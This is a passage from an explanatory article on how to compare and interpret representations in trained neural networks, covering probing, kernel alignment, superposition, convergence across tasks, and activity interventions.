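Comparing trained and untrained networks solves this problem but doesn't show whether the network uses the decoded information. In the four-cluster task, decoding accuracy for the untrained dichotomies rose during training in ReLU networks, although the correct output depended only on the label. Suppose that one ReLU unit responds only to cluster x₁ and another only to cluster x₂, each with an activation of 1 and a readout weight of 1. A probe can tell the two clusters apart perfectly, but this distinction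 is a by-product of how the units learned, and replacing the pattern (1, 0) with (0, 1) leaves the output at 1.

A failed probe is equally ambiguous, because a system can compute with a variable that no simple decoder can find. *Representation biases* discusses the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. Every intermediate step contains the information the computation needs, but in a form designed to be unreadable without the key. There is no reason to expect trained networks to work this way.

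### Different solutions and misleading scores

Similarity between networks may reflect the training method more than the task. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* trained 40 recurrent Tanh networks on each of three tasks, with ten random seeds at each of four initial weight scales. The networks for a given task converged on essentially the same solution. Further networks, which were penalized during training when their activity could linearly predict that of earlier networks, solved the tasks differently.

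In one task, the networks had to remember an angle. The standard networks stored it as a steady state on a ring, but the first penalised network stored it in activity that kept rotating. In another task, a context cue determined which of two signals the network had to add up over time. A linear decoder could read the context accurately from the standard networks, but only a nonlinear decoder could read it with similar accuracy from the first penalised network.

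The penalised networks also behaved differently under conditions that were rare or absent in training. The standard networks usually did better in familiar conditions, but when both the noise and the proportion of time spent remembering were high, the first penalised network remembered angles considerably better. In this case, networks that differed in geometry also differed in function, and a comparison under training conditions would largely have missed the functional differences.

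Penalising kernel alignment would have allowed a trivial solution, in which a network keeps the old mechanism and adds large, irrelevant activity until the alignment is close to zero. Penalising how well the old network predicts the penalised one has the same weakness. Predicting the old network from the penalised one avoids it, because a linear regression can still recover the old mechanism despite the irrelevant activity. The direction of prediction matters for the same reason in Tanh networks with unused units, where every feature of the smallest network remains linearly recoverable.

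Superposition can lower alignment scores even when two networks represent the same features. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) analysed measures that pair individual units across two networks. If each unit in one network encodes a single feature and each unit in the other mixes n independent features equally, the highest correlation between a unit in one and a unit in the other is 1/√n. For three features this is 0.58, even if both networks carry the same information.

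Longon and colleagues compared pairs of toy models that compressed 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 units. Almost every unit combined the shared features differently from its best match in the other model, with a correlation below 0.5. They then trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activity as a larger set of rarely active features, and compared these features instead of the units. The similarity score rose sharply for the models with 16 and 32 units but fell for those with 8, possibly because the two models had kept different features.

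Kernel alignment also has this problem. Suppose two models each store four features in two dimensions as two opposite pairs, as in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. One model pairs feature 1 with feature 2 and feature 3 with feature 4, and the other pairs feature 1 with feature 3 and feature 2 with feature 4. Both models exactly reconstruct any input with a single active feature, but the alignment of their kernel matrices for these inputs is only 0.5.

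### Whether harder tasks force convergence

Networks with different architectures and training tasks often develop similar representations. According to one explanation, which Theiss and colleagues attribute to Cao and Yamins, hard problems have fewer solutions than easy ones, so networks must become more alike as they solve harder or more varied tasks. If this were true, similarity between a capable network and a brain would be strong evidence that they work the same way.

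Theiss and colleagues object that larger models usually perform the harder tasks. A harder function may need more essential features, but a wider network also has more room for auxiliary ones, so its range of possible geometries need not shrink. Difficulty alone therefore can't guarantee convergence. Trained networks may still converge, because training may favour economical solutions, and a varied task may leave fewer of them.

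In a linear network, the hidden layer has to preserve more directions of the input as the number of independent targets grows, so two networks that learn all the targets must have more information in common. But an invertible map can rearrange the hidden representations in almost any way without losing this information. More demanding tasks can therefore increase the information that is decodable from both networks without making the distances and angles in their representations match.

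The available experiments give little support to the stronger version. Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on several easy features and others on several hard ones. Networks trained on the same hard features resembled each other less than they resembled networks that had learned only easy features from overlapping inputs. The recurrent networks, however, converged when trained on simple tasks, even though those tasks have other solutions. Difficulty was therefore not sufficient for convergence in the first case and not necessary in the second.

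These are small, artificial tasks, and a parity problem with many equivalent solutions may be a poor model of learning to recognise objects or predict text. Lampinen and colleagues leave open whether convergence in larger systems reflects shared constraints on learning or just a few easy features that every system learns and that dominate every comparison. One could test this by removing the easiest features from the hidden activity and checking whether the remaining geometry is still similar across networks. It would also be useful to make the task harder while keeping the network's width fixed.

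### Better comparisons and interventions

A simple way to separate the effects of the task from other influences is to compare trained networks that differ in random seed and activation function, and ideally also in width and initial weight scale. If the label axis appears with both Tanh and ReLU but the differences within classes are prominent only with ReLU, those differences reflect the activation function more than the task. When models are compared with a brain area, the spread of scores across such networks also shows how large a difference between two models must be to be meaningful.

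An untrained network with the same architecture provides the baseline for probes and similarity scores. For a trained layer, it helps to report centred kernel alignment, linear prediction in both directions, and decoding of variables the task doesn't require. If layer A predicts layer B well but B predicts A poorly, A probably contains extra activity that lowers their alignment.

Agreement between measures is weaker evidence than it may seem, because many of them give the most weight to high-variance features. Lampinen and colleagues warn that ignoring variance altogether is also a problem, since most directions in a layer may be noise. Removing features one at a time and repeating the comparison is a reasonable compromise when the researcher knows which features to remove.

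If the weights of a ReLU network with one hidden layer are known, one can also correct for arbitrary scaling. Multiplying each unit's responses by the square root of a ratio, the length of its readout weight vector over the length of its input weight vector (including the bias), gives them the size they would have if the unit's weights were balanced. For the expanded XOR network, this sets the unused units to zero and restores the smallest-weight kernel. Groups of units that cancel each other must be merged first. This correction can't be applied to a brain recording because the necessary weights are unknown.

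Finding out whether a network uses a feature requires changing the network's activity. In the network with the easy and the hard feature, Lampinen and colleagues calculated the average difference in hidden activity between inputs with and without each feature, then added or subtracted a multiple of this difference. Moving the activity along the easy direction flipped the easy answer for every input without affecting the hard one. Moving it along the hard direction flipped the hard answer and didn't affect the easy one unless the change was extremely large. Flipping the hard answer also took a much smaller change, so the network was more sensitive to the direction with less variance.

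Interventions can miss features that a network uses, because researchers usually choose what to intervene on with the same variance-based methods. A strong intervention on one feature can also override another's contribution, so that the first appears to be the only cause. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible and checking which parts of it the identified features explain. In the network with two outputs, keeping only the first two principal components would probably preserve the easy answers and lose most of the hard ones, which would show that the analysis was incomplete.
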